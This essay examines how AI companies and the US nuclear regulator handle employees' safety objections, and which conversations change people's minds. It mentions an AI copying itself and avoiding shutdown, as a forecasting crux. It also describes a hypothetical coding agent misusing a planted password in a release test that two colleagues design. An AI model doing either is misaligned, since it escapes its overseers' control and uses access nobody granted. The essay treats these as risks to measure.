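In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that the units with better leadership and more openness recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes, not more likely to make them. This surprising result helped lead to her work on psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. Teams whose members felt safer asked for more help and discussed their errors more, and observers rated their work more highly.

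Both studies found correlations, so they can't rule out that success makes a team feel safe, or that good managers produce both. They also don't show that one polite reply from an executive can make a team feel safe. But they give companies a reason to distrust a low count of reported problems.

In an experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for what they already believed. An executive who asks a loyal deputy to argue the other side may therefore become more confident without becoming better informed.

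These were brief exercises with nothing at stake for the participants. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's advice alone. An appointed critic is probably worth having when nobody objects, but when the engineer does object, the executive should invite the engineer instead.

The best-known evidence on hotlines comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), who analysed more than a million internal reports from American public companies. The records came from NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's hotline. An increase of one standard deviation in employees' use of the system was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlements over the next three years.

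The researchers could adjust for differences such as company size but could not assign hotlines at random, so good management may explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or accounting, and nobody has done a comparable study of AI safety concerns. Lawsuits would be a poor measure for such a study, because the worst outcomes are rare and may not end in court.

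### A procedure built for disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent about 50 years working out how to handle an expert who thinks a permitted decision is unsafe, a problem that AI companies now face. The NRC licenses and inspects civilian reactors, and its staff can file a Differing Professional Opinion, a formal objection to a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC traces the process to about 1976, apparently after people had raised technical concerns in public. Staff don't have to allege misconduct to file an objection, and allegations of misconduct go to the agency's Inspector General instead.

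Under the directive in NRC (2023), almost any employee or contractor could file an objection, though commissioners and certain policy staff could not. The agency expected people to talk to their managers first. The written objection had to explain the disputed position, the alternative and the likely consequences of doing nothing. It also had to rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Fully anonymous objections did not qualify, but an employee who wanted confidentiality could ask a manager to file the objection and relay messages.

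A programme manager screened each filing within about 10 business days and could bring the employee and the decision maker together to settle it quickly. If they didn't agree, the agency appointed a panel, normally of three people, one from a list the employee supplied. The chair was a senior person, usually from another office, and could never be the employee's boss or boss's boss. Where possible, the panel also excluded anyone who had helped form the disputed position.

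The panel first had to write a short summary of the issues and ask the employee to agree to it. It then reviewed only those issues and was not supposed to consider the employee's motives or qualifications. These rules protect an engineer with an unpopular argument, but someone who leaves a point out of the original filing may have to start again.

After the panel reported, the head of the office that had produced the disputed document usually made the decision. That person could reject the panel's advice but had to explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. Letting the office head decide was the procedure's weakest point, because office heads have an interest in defending their office's work. Employees, but not contractors, then had 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves.

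An employee who lost still had to carry out the work that followed from the decision. In return, the directive barred managers from counting a filing against anyone in a performance appraisal, and let employees prepare their case during working hours. Employees could also ask the agency to publish the file once the case was closed.

The NRC added the appeal late in the programme's history, after a special panel recommended it along with steps to reduce the fear of retaliation (NRC, 2002). Its revised directive reflected the panel's work and an Inspector General's audit from 2000.

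The procedure was also slow, with a target of 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. If the engineer had filed on 1 March 2027 under those rules, a decision could have taken until September and an appeal into January 2028. A separate "non-concurrence" process, which let staff object to a draft before the agency adopted it, would suit the engineer better, but it historically took 59 business days.

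In March 2026 the NRC cut its target times to 11 to 21 business days for a Differing Professional Opinion and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff now rank each objection by safety importance, check whether the agency has already answered it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said, "We don’t want to spend years resolving an issue if it’s not that important."

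*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, had already recommended matching effort to an issue's importance. But someone has to judge that importance before anyone has examined the issue fully. If the same managers had done a quick screening on the night before the Challenger launch, they might have ranked the seals as a familiar problem.

### Whether the staff trust it

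The NRC's staff have mixed views of the process. Of the agency's 2,802 employees, 2,132 answered a survey for its Office of the Inspector General (2020) in early 2020. Fewer than half of the answers were favourable on four of the 13 topics, including the processes for differing views. Non-supervisory staff rated those processes significantly lower than the agency as a whole did.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the survey partly asked whether people knew about the processes, and "don't know" did not count as a favourable answer. Many employees also said they were comfortable expressing contrasting views to their co-workers. According to Nuclear News, staff use the two formal processes about 10 times a year or fewer, so most can know them only by reputation.

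In a 2015 survey, 68 per cent of employees at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone who met a negative reaction within the previous year after raising a differing view. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) takes these figures from the agency's own study. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety.

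Some of the most alarming figures in that study are close to worthless. Utility Dive reported that everyone who had filed an objection and answered a 2016 survey felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. But every result in that survey was either 0 or 100 per cent, and Lochbaum noted that there may have been only one respondent. He also said that more than one person who had filed an objection told him privately of negative consequences. Those accounts suggest that retaliation sometimes happened, but they don't establish how often.

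Harrison collected more than 400 complaints and worries about the two processes. The people who filed objections mostly doubted that the review would reach the right answer, while the managers who decided them mostly thought it took too much time and effort. He warned that one bad experience could deter the person who filed and anyone who heard about it. He thought the agency most needed someone skilled at resolving conflict, such as an ombudsman (an impartial official who helps people settle complaints).

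The 2026 reform mainly addresses the managers' complaint. King says it won't make reviews less thorough. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are too few to show whether the answers were as good. The agency may also struggle to find independent experts. At a budget hearing covered in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior specialists, and hired 59.

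The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, is a lighter process, with no independent panel and no appeal. Diplomats who object to American foreign policy can write to the department's Policy Planning Staff, who advise the Secretary of State and must normally send a substantive reply within about 60 working days. The channel gets warnings to senior officials but doesn't require them to act. In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Formal protection against retaliation also has limits. In 1971 the Nixon administration removed Archer Blood from his post as consul general in Dhaka after he sent a telegram of dissent about the killings in East Pakistan.

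### How AI developers compare

OpenAI's policy of January 2026 is the easiest to judge because it is public. AIWI had reviewed the previous version with outside experts and made 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI expanded the policy from 3 pages to 13, strengthened its Compliance team and created a separate category for safety concerns. It told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI can't be credited with all of the changes.

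The remaining gaps matter most to employees whose concerns are rejected. AIWI found no way to appeal, and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system works or reports the results to its board or staff. It also could not tell how independent the Compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down.

OpenAI's policy provides for a check 30 to 45 days after a case closes, but only in cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment. Even if OpenAI extended the check to safety concerns, an engineer whose safety review closed on 10 March would get it between 9 and 24 April, probably before the next round of promotions.

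The Future of Life Institute scored eight companies in late 2025, before OpenAI published this policy. On items scored up to 10, Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, while the three Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) scored between 0 and 0.5. The top three did well on what employees may report but badly on what happens after a report.

| What the institute looked for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
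|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting breaches of safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| An impartial person or department to receive reports | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Independent, expert and well-resourced investigators | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for at least 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
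| Regular measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero may sometimes mean only that the institute could not find the evidence. Google DeepMind scored 0 for confirming receipt within seven days, although it had told the institute that it does so. The scores also cover written rules, so a company may handle concerns better or worse in practice than its score suggests. Written rules still matter, because employees can't rely on an unwritten right of appeal.

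### Reviewers from outside

A company can't find out whether its staff trust its procedure just by asking them, because employees who fear their employer may not say so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dealt with this problem at the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut. In 1996, after workers there complained of retaliation, it ordered the owner to hire an independent team, subject to NRC approval, to oversee how the company handled workers' safety concerns. The team interviewed employees and reported to both the NRC and the company. The order stayed in force until 1999.

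Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. The evaluators' main task is to examine models and safeguards, but over months inside a company they could also learn how it treats objections. For example, they could read a sample of closed cases and ask the employee who raised each concern whether the company summarized it fairly.

Evaluators could also find concerns that nobody has reported by interviewing staff. If one in ten of a company's technical staff were withholding a serious worry, an evaluator who interviewed 30 of them at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of meeting at least one such person. That person would still have to speak frankly, which is unlikely if the company chooses who is interviewed or learns what they said.

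OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research require assessors to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone it hasn't approved, so the assessors are of little help to an engineer who is afraid of the company. OpenAI could fix this without making its secrets public by letting assessors choose their own interviewees and speak to them in private under the same duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's evaluators will need the same freedom if they are to hear from frightened staff.

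### The companies' case for handling concerns themselves

Developers have good reasons to handle concerns internally first. The colleague who checked the filters did so quickly, while an outsider might have spent weeks learning how they work. Details of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, so the company should limit who sees them. Executives also have to make decisions that people disagree about, and if every disagreement led to a formal investigation, managers would treat objections as accusations and try to keep them off the record.

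These are arguments for keeping the process internal and for treating a concern about a judgement call differently from a report of fraud. They don't weaken the case for written reasons, an appeal or a later check for retaliation, because a company can provide all three internally. The NRC offers written reasons and an appeal while protecting nuclear secrets.

A company might also worry about receiving more objections than it can handle. NRC staff make thousands of decisions a year but take only about 10 disagreements or fewer through the formal processes. AI researchers might object more often, and some NRC staff may hold back because they distrust the system, but the figure gives little reason to expect an unmanageable number. A company could also ask for the same things the NRC did, including an informal conversation first and a written case. Handling the remaining objections would cost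 little compared with the launches concerned.

### Signs that the system is failing

A manager who receives no reports for a year can't tell from that alone whether staff have few serious concerns or are unwilling to report them. Suppose a company has 300 technical staff, 5 per cent of whom come to hold a serious safety concern in a given year, and half of those would report it. The company should expect seven or eight reports, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 2,000. If it gets none, its staff are either much less worried or much less willing to speak than the example assumes.

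Harrison made the same point about the NRC, where he thought the number of objections could rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Most other warning signs have an innocent explanation too, so each needs a follow-up.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports anything | Staff settle problems in ordinary meetings | Ask in an anonymous survey who has held back a serious concern |
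| Reviews never change a decision | The objections were weak | Have an outsider re-examine a sample |
| Most reports are anonymous | The hotline is convenient | Ask staff whether they would sign their names |
| Reviews finish after the launch | The issues were complicated | See whether anyone considered delaying the launch |
| People who object soon leave | They were already unhappy | Compare them with similar colleagues over two years |
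| The same concern keeps coming back | One person won't accept the answer | See whether the reply addressed the summary that the person agreed to |
| Executives first read of a problem in the press | The source never raised it at work | Search earlier messages and meeting notes for the same concern, without hunting for the source |

Employees whose objections failed are the best judges of how a company handles concerns. Someone who got a launch delayed will probably think well of the process even if it has faults. Some months after rejecting an objection, the company should ask the employee who raised it whether the reviewers understood the argument, whether their reasons made sense, and whether the employee would raise another concern. If most of these employees would, the company can reasonably believe that it still hears about problems that are inconvenient for its executives.

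## Which conversations lead people to reconsider

Two well-informed people can go through a fair procedure and still disagree about how dangerous a model is. Researchers have tested several kinds of conversation that might narrow such disagreements. None of the main trials studied employees arguing about their own company's model, so the results apply to them only indirectly.

### Eight weeks of argument

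In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 of them as "concerned". These were mostly AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. The other 11 were "sceptics", including nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

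The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's position and then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates for 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

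After eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. News events caused much of this small change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected.

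Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two sides changed their views so little. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side had. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants considered alignment an unsolved technical problem that companies had commercial reasons to neglect.

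The cruxes help explain the deadlock. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if a given event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
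| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

The evaluator's finding was one of the best cruxes, because it would make the sceptics ten times as worried. But the sceptics gave it only a 1 per cent chance, while the concerned group gave it 25 per cent. Learning whether it happened would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

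Someone with a very low estimate of the risk would be inconsistent to expect that estimate to rise much. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent but sees a 20 per cent chance of soon putting it at 1 per cent, the average of their possible future estimates is at least 0.2 per cent, so their current estimate should already be at least that high. A sceptic can therefore be open to evidence and still expect almost any conversation to leave their estimate about the same.

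Both groups also said they would learn a lot if people they trusted changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably more because such a change would suggest surprising new evidence than because people like to agree with their peers. A respected colleague who reconsiders could therefore influence an employee more than a stranger with a better argument.

The groups disagreed about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Sceptics put the chance of a much broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, quite close to the concerned group's 40 per cent.

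*Why They Disagree* (2025), which classifies the premises behind disagreements about AI risk, also suggests that people differ mainly over how the world works. Of the premises at the root of disputes about existential risk, 40 per cent concerned causes and 26 per cent were forecasts, compared with 29 and 11 per cent of premises in general. Value judgements were less common than usual. Evidence could in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, though perhaps not before a launch.

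An employee who wants to change a decision may not need to settle disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is. One sceptic in a forecasting project thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance. Two colleagues with those estimates could agree to run another test that day instead of arguing for months about the number.

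### What moves AI researchers

People who haven't yet thought much about AI risk seem easier to influence. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes interviews that Vael Gates held in early 2022 with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

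These results look much better than those of the forecasting project, but they measure something different. A researcher could report a lasting effect after learning one new idea, without becoming more worried. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have reported an effect to be polite to an interviewer they had liked. Only 41 per cent of the researchers had previously heard of AI alignment, so the arguments were new to many of them. Gates thought those who had never considered when human-level AI might arrive were more likely to revise their estimates during the interview.

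Gates and Collin Burns also showed 28 machine-learning researchers introductory texts on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical texts written for a machine-learning audience, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to more philosophical ones. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* noticed that the essays most direct about existential risk were unpopular. Readers can like a text because it leaves out the claim they would dispute, so these ratings are a poor guide to what would change anyone's mind.

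*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to a proper test. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, and 111 took part. Each rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

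Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no clear effect from any one text. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A short excerpt is also a weak test of persuasion because readers couldn't ask questions.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. In his survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the forecasting project had read the arguments, could repeat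 them and still disagreed. Explaining the ideas is worth doing for a colleague who hasn't met them, but it probably won't change the views of one who has.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar difference in a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Newcomers to the subject were more worried by the end of the evening, while the self-described experts who changed their estimates only lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so this is at most a hint that a good discussion need not make people more worried.

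Appeals to authority may not work well either. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the argument that experts are worried did worse than every other argument for AI risk. The participants were not choosing between named colleagues whose work they knew, so the result is compatible with the forecasters' interest in what their peers think. An engineer learns little about a particular model from hearing that Geoffrey Hinton is worried, but may learn a lot from hearing that the person who built the filters is worried.

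Scientists who collaborate with their critics are the people in this research most like insiders, because they know the subject and have a reputation at stake. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer. Few had abandoned their theory, but some had learned when it held and when their opponent's did. An engineer and an executive could similarly find that a short test is good enough for one kind of danger and useless for another.

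### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a way of talking to voters about a subject on which they may be prejudiced. A canvasser asks the voter to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 10, then listens without criticising as the voter explains the number. The canvasser then asks about a personal experience that might be relevant, such as a time when someone judged the voter for being different, and tells a similar story of their own. Finally, the voter considers how those experiences relate to the policy and gives a new rating.

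David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) tested this with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked to some for about ten minutes about transgender people and to others about recycling. The first group became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the difference lasted at least three months. Broockman and Kalla had good reason to be careful, because they had earlier helped uncover irregularities in a famous study of similar canvassing, which *Science* retracted in 2015.

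Their later experiments found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2020) reported three trials with 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations that added an exchange of stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. An effect of that size would move an average voter from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

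Listening well may not help to persuade people. In ten-minute video calls about unauthorised immigrants, Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat (2025) separately varied whether the persuader told a story and whether they listened well. The story changed attitudes. Good listening made people think better of the persuader but didn't make the story more persuasive.

Deep canvassing is poorly suited to an argument about a safety test. The voters were judging how to treat a group of people, and a story can show what it is like to belong to that group. A story about feeling uneasy before an earlier launch doesn't show whether the new filters work. Unlike a canvasser, who leaves after ten minutes, colleagues also have to work together the next day, and one of them may own shares whose value depends on the launch.

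Asking for a relevant experience might still help. The engineer could ask the executive about an earlier launch in which a late test found something surprising, and the executive could ask about a delay that turned out to be unnecessary. Both stories are limited evidence, so the two of them should then ask how often such things happen.

### Motivational interviewing

Counsellors developed motivational interviewing for people who are unsure about changing their behaviour, such as heavy drinkers. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what the client seems to mean and asks permission before offering information. Counsellors often ask how important the change is to the client on a scale of 0 to 10. If the client says 4, the counsellor asks, "Why 4 and not 0?" The answer is a reason for change in the client's own words. Once the client has given enough reasons, the counsellor and client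 make a plan together.

In a meta-analysis of 119 studies of motivational interviewing, Brad Lundahl and colleagues (2010) found an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations compared with little or no treatment. Compared with other specific treatments, the effect was 0.09 and could have been due to chance. Most of the studies measured behavior such as drinking, smoking and drug use, so they show that motivational interviewing can help people change what they do, but provide little evidence on whether it makes their beliefs more accurate.

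Questions that draw out a person's own reasons for speaking up are more useful to an employee who already has doubts than to one who has none. Suppose a researcher privately thinks a launch is reckless but keeps quiet because a large block of shares vests in the autumn. A friend could ask the researcher to rate how important it is to speak up, then ask why the rating isn't lower and what makes speaking up hard. The researcher might then see that talking privately to the head of testing would put very little at risk. If the researcher thinks the launch is safe, the same questions won't provide any new information about the model.

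A counsellor normally steers a drinker towards drinking less, which is often why the drinker came. A colleague who hasn't asked for help hasn't agreed to be steered, and "Why 4 and not 0?" invites reasons on only one side. William Miller, who created the method, and Gary Rose (2015) reviewed evidence that asking ambivalent people to list the arguments on both sides tends to weaken their commitment to change, so they advised counsellors to do that only when they want to stay neutral. Colleagues discussing whether a launch is safe should stay neutral, so the friend should also ask, "Why 4 and not 10?"

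### Answering a person's own reasons

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. In one group, GPT-4 Turbo responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group talked to it about something unrelated. Participants then rated their belief again.

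Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average (from 80 to 64, for example), and the drop was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the middle of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether people listened because they saw the AI as neutral, and found that the conversations still reduced belief in conspiracies when participants thought they were talking to a human. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people who believed their opponent in a debate was an AI moved further towards the opponent's view. That was only a correlation, and some people may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had come to agree with it.

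Facts seem to matter more than personalizing the conversation. In later experiments by Costello and his colleagues, the effect largely disappeared when they told the AI to persuade without using facts. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had AI argue about controversial US political issues and found that its messages were about equally persuasive whether or not it adapted them to the reader or let the reader reply. If facts do matter more, asking for a colleague's reasons helps mainly because it shows which facts are missing.

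This method transfers better than the other two to disagreements inside a company. But Costello's team chose beliefs that were nearly always false, and the AI could draw on a huge public record to answer them. Nobody has a record of what an unreleased model will do. The persuader may also be the one who is wrong, so both people should give their reasons and respond to each other's.

Inside knowledge can make up for some of this. The colleague who checked the filters against the engineer's list of missed problems addressed the engineer's own reason for objecting, and the engineer narrowed the objection. A general argument about whether AI companies are reckless would have taken longer and probably changed neither person's mind, just as a friend's general warning did not change Coxon's.

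### When money and colleagues pull the other way

A financial stake can bias how people read evidence even when they are trying to be fair. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues showed this by giving pairs of students the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident. One student played the injured motorcyclist and the other the defendant, and they negotiated a settlement for a little real money. The students also guessed what the judge had awarded, and those playing the motorcyclist guessed much higher than those playing the defendant.

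In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) told some students about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4 per cent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The result may not apply to researchers with millions in shares, because the students had only a few dollars at stake, and a settlement isn't necessarily the right answer. But an executive and an engineer could each list the weaknesses in their own case in ten minutes, and it is harder for either to dismiss a weakness that they wrote down themselves.

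Employees also find it harder to reconsider when their colleagues all agree, because anyone who admits doubt in a meeting may lose standing with everyone there. People can think aloud in private, so it is sensible to hold the first conversation one-on-one and let the other person decide when to tell anyone that they have changed their mind.

### A disagreement about a release

Suppose Ruth and Imran work on a coding agent that their company plans to release on 3 May 2027. The agent will work on customers' computers without asking permission for each step. On 8 April, Ruth tells Imran she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will have to restrict the agent within three months because it uses access nobody gave it. Imran puts the chance at 5 per cent. Both say they would postpone the release if they thought the chance was above 10 per cent.

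Ruth asks Imran what would change his mind. "Seeing it happen on ordinary work," he says, "not in a puzzle built to trap it." When he asks her the same question, she says, "If it had plenty of chances and didn't take them."

So they design a test whose result both would accept as evidence. The agent will do 200 tasks copied from real customers' work, with a stray password left in a file each time. Reading the file is fine, but using the password counts as misuse. They decide that two or more misuses will be a bad result and fewer will be a clean one, and they agree to meet again on Thursday 22 April.

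They also write down how likely they think a bad result is. If the agent is dangerous enough to need restricting, they expect a bad result 80 per cent of the time, rather than always, because the agent might recognise the test and behave well. If the agent is safe enough not to need restricting, they still expect a bad result 10 per cent of the time. These figures determine how far each of them should change their view after seeing the result.

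| | Estimate on 8 April | After a bad result | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 77% | 9% |
| Imran | 5% | 30% | 1% |

In one version of the story, the agent uses the password in six runs. Imran first objects that two of the tasks were odd. "Take those two out, then," says Ruth. "That still leaves four." Imran looks at what they wrote on the 8th. "I still think we'd probably be fine," he says, "but I said ten per cent, and I'm at thirty." They go together to the executive who set the date and ask for a delay.

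In the other version, the agent never touches the password. "I really expected it to take the bait," says Ruth. Imran asks whether she thinks it knew it was being tested. "It might have," she says, "but I allowed for that when we set this up, so I can't count it again now." She moves to 9 per cent and stops asking for a delay.

The bad result leaves them further apart in percentage points, but they agree about what to do because both are now above 10 per cent. They also agree after the clean result, which leaves both below 10 per cent. A test won't always produce agreement. If Ruth had started at 40 per cent, a clean result would have left her at 13, and she would still have wanted to postpone. They would then need another test, or someone with the authority to decide.

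Real colleagues may also disagree about how much they can learn from a test. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that, when asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried forecaster might have pictured it defying a powerful government, and a sceptic might have pictured a technicality. Ruth and Imran avoid some of this by deciding in advance what counts as using the password. If they couldn't agree on the 80 and 10 per cent either, they would know that they disagreed about the test, and could ask someone who has run similar tests.

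### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Ruth can try to persuade Imran without deceiving him, as long as he knows what she wants. If she has already decided to campaign against the release but pretends to be undecided, he may share doubts he wouldn't have shared with a campaigner. A manager deceives staff in the same way by inviting them to an informal chat about safety to find out who might object. A simple check is whether the conversation would still work if the other person knew its purpose.

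Pressure is another way to get agreement without giving a reason. Ruth might raise the subject in front of Imran's friends, keep pressing him late into the evening, or tell him that anyone who cared about people would agree with her. The executive might mention his next share award. Imran learns nothing about the agent from any of this, and he may say yes just to end the conversation.

Selective evidence is harder to spot because every part of it can be true. If the agent misused the password once in 200 runs, Ruth could frighten Imran by showing him only that run, and the company could reassure its staff by leaving it out. Both should report that the misuse happened in one run out of 200.

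People who get better at persuading may also become less truthful. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the techniques that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That finding is about AI models, but a person who judges a conversation by whether the other side gave in has a similar incentive to exaggerate. Ruth would do better to judge hers by whether she and Imran could each explain the other's view accurately to someone else. Imran should also be free to stay at 5 per cent without her telling their colleagues that he doesn't care about safety.

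## What exit counselling can and cannot teach

Ruth and Imran both wanted to talk, but families of people in high-control groups often start with someone who refuses to discuss the group. Exit counselling grew out of these families' attempts to deal with that refusal. It consists of voluntary, informative conversations meant to help a member reassess their membership. A frontier developer is very different from a religious sect, but mission, friendship and money also bind people to it, so an employee's worried friend or relative might hope to use some of the same methods.

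### From abduction to conversation

In 1971 Ted Patrick, who handled community relations for California governor Ronald Reagan, began investigating a religious movement called the Children of God after its members tried to recruit his son and nephew. He concluded that such groups "programmed" people and that only force could undo it, a remedy he called deprogramming.

*Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how parents or deprogrammers would grab a member, drive them to a prearranged place, hold them there and argue with them, sometimes attacking their beliefs or leader. According to Giambalvo's *From Deprogramming to Thought Reform Consultation*, deprogrammers often wanted to shock members into thinking again, and some burned pictures of the leader to do it. Several former members told Giambalvo about handcuffs, weapons and sexual abuse, though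 she thinks such cases were a minority. Giambalvo and Szimhart both worked as exit counsellors, so they are describing the history of their own trade.

Opponents of deprogramming weren't always reliable either. In 1976 and 1977, a fake manual for deprogrammers circulated in several countries. It instructed them to starve their captives, keep them awake and have sex with them. The American Civil Liberties Union received it as genuine, but evidence later linked it to the Church of Scientology.

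American judges at first granted many parents temporary legal control over their adult children. In 1977 a California appeals court threw out several of these orders, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. Deprogrammers who continued without a court order risked prosecution for kidnapping.

The case that ended the practice in the United States began in January 1991, when the deprogrammer Rick Ross and his team seized Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church near Seattle. Scott's mother had hired Ross after he persuaded her two younger sons to leave the church. The attempt failed, and Scott sued with help from a Church of Scientology lawyer, as Christianity Today reported. A jury awarded him nearly $5 million in 1995. It ordered the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had referred his mother to Ross, to pay $1,087,500 of that, according to The Seattle Times' *Supreme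 Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999).

The network went bankrupt, and opponents of its views took over its name. Whether it deserved this is debatable. In 1988 its board had banned staff from taking part in forcible deprogramming, and Scott never alleged that its paid staff knew about his abduction. But the courts found that its volunteers routinely referred callers to deprogrammers. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Scott v. Ross* (1998) and then refused a rehearing over Judge Alex Kozinski's dissent.

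Many practitioners had stopped using force before the verdict. Some had trained as psychologists or social workers and could have lost their careers over a kidnapping. Others had found that members would often listen without being locked up. People who had spent decades in a group also needed longer conversations than a few days of confrontation allowed.

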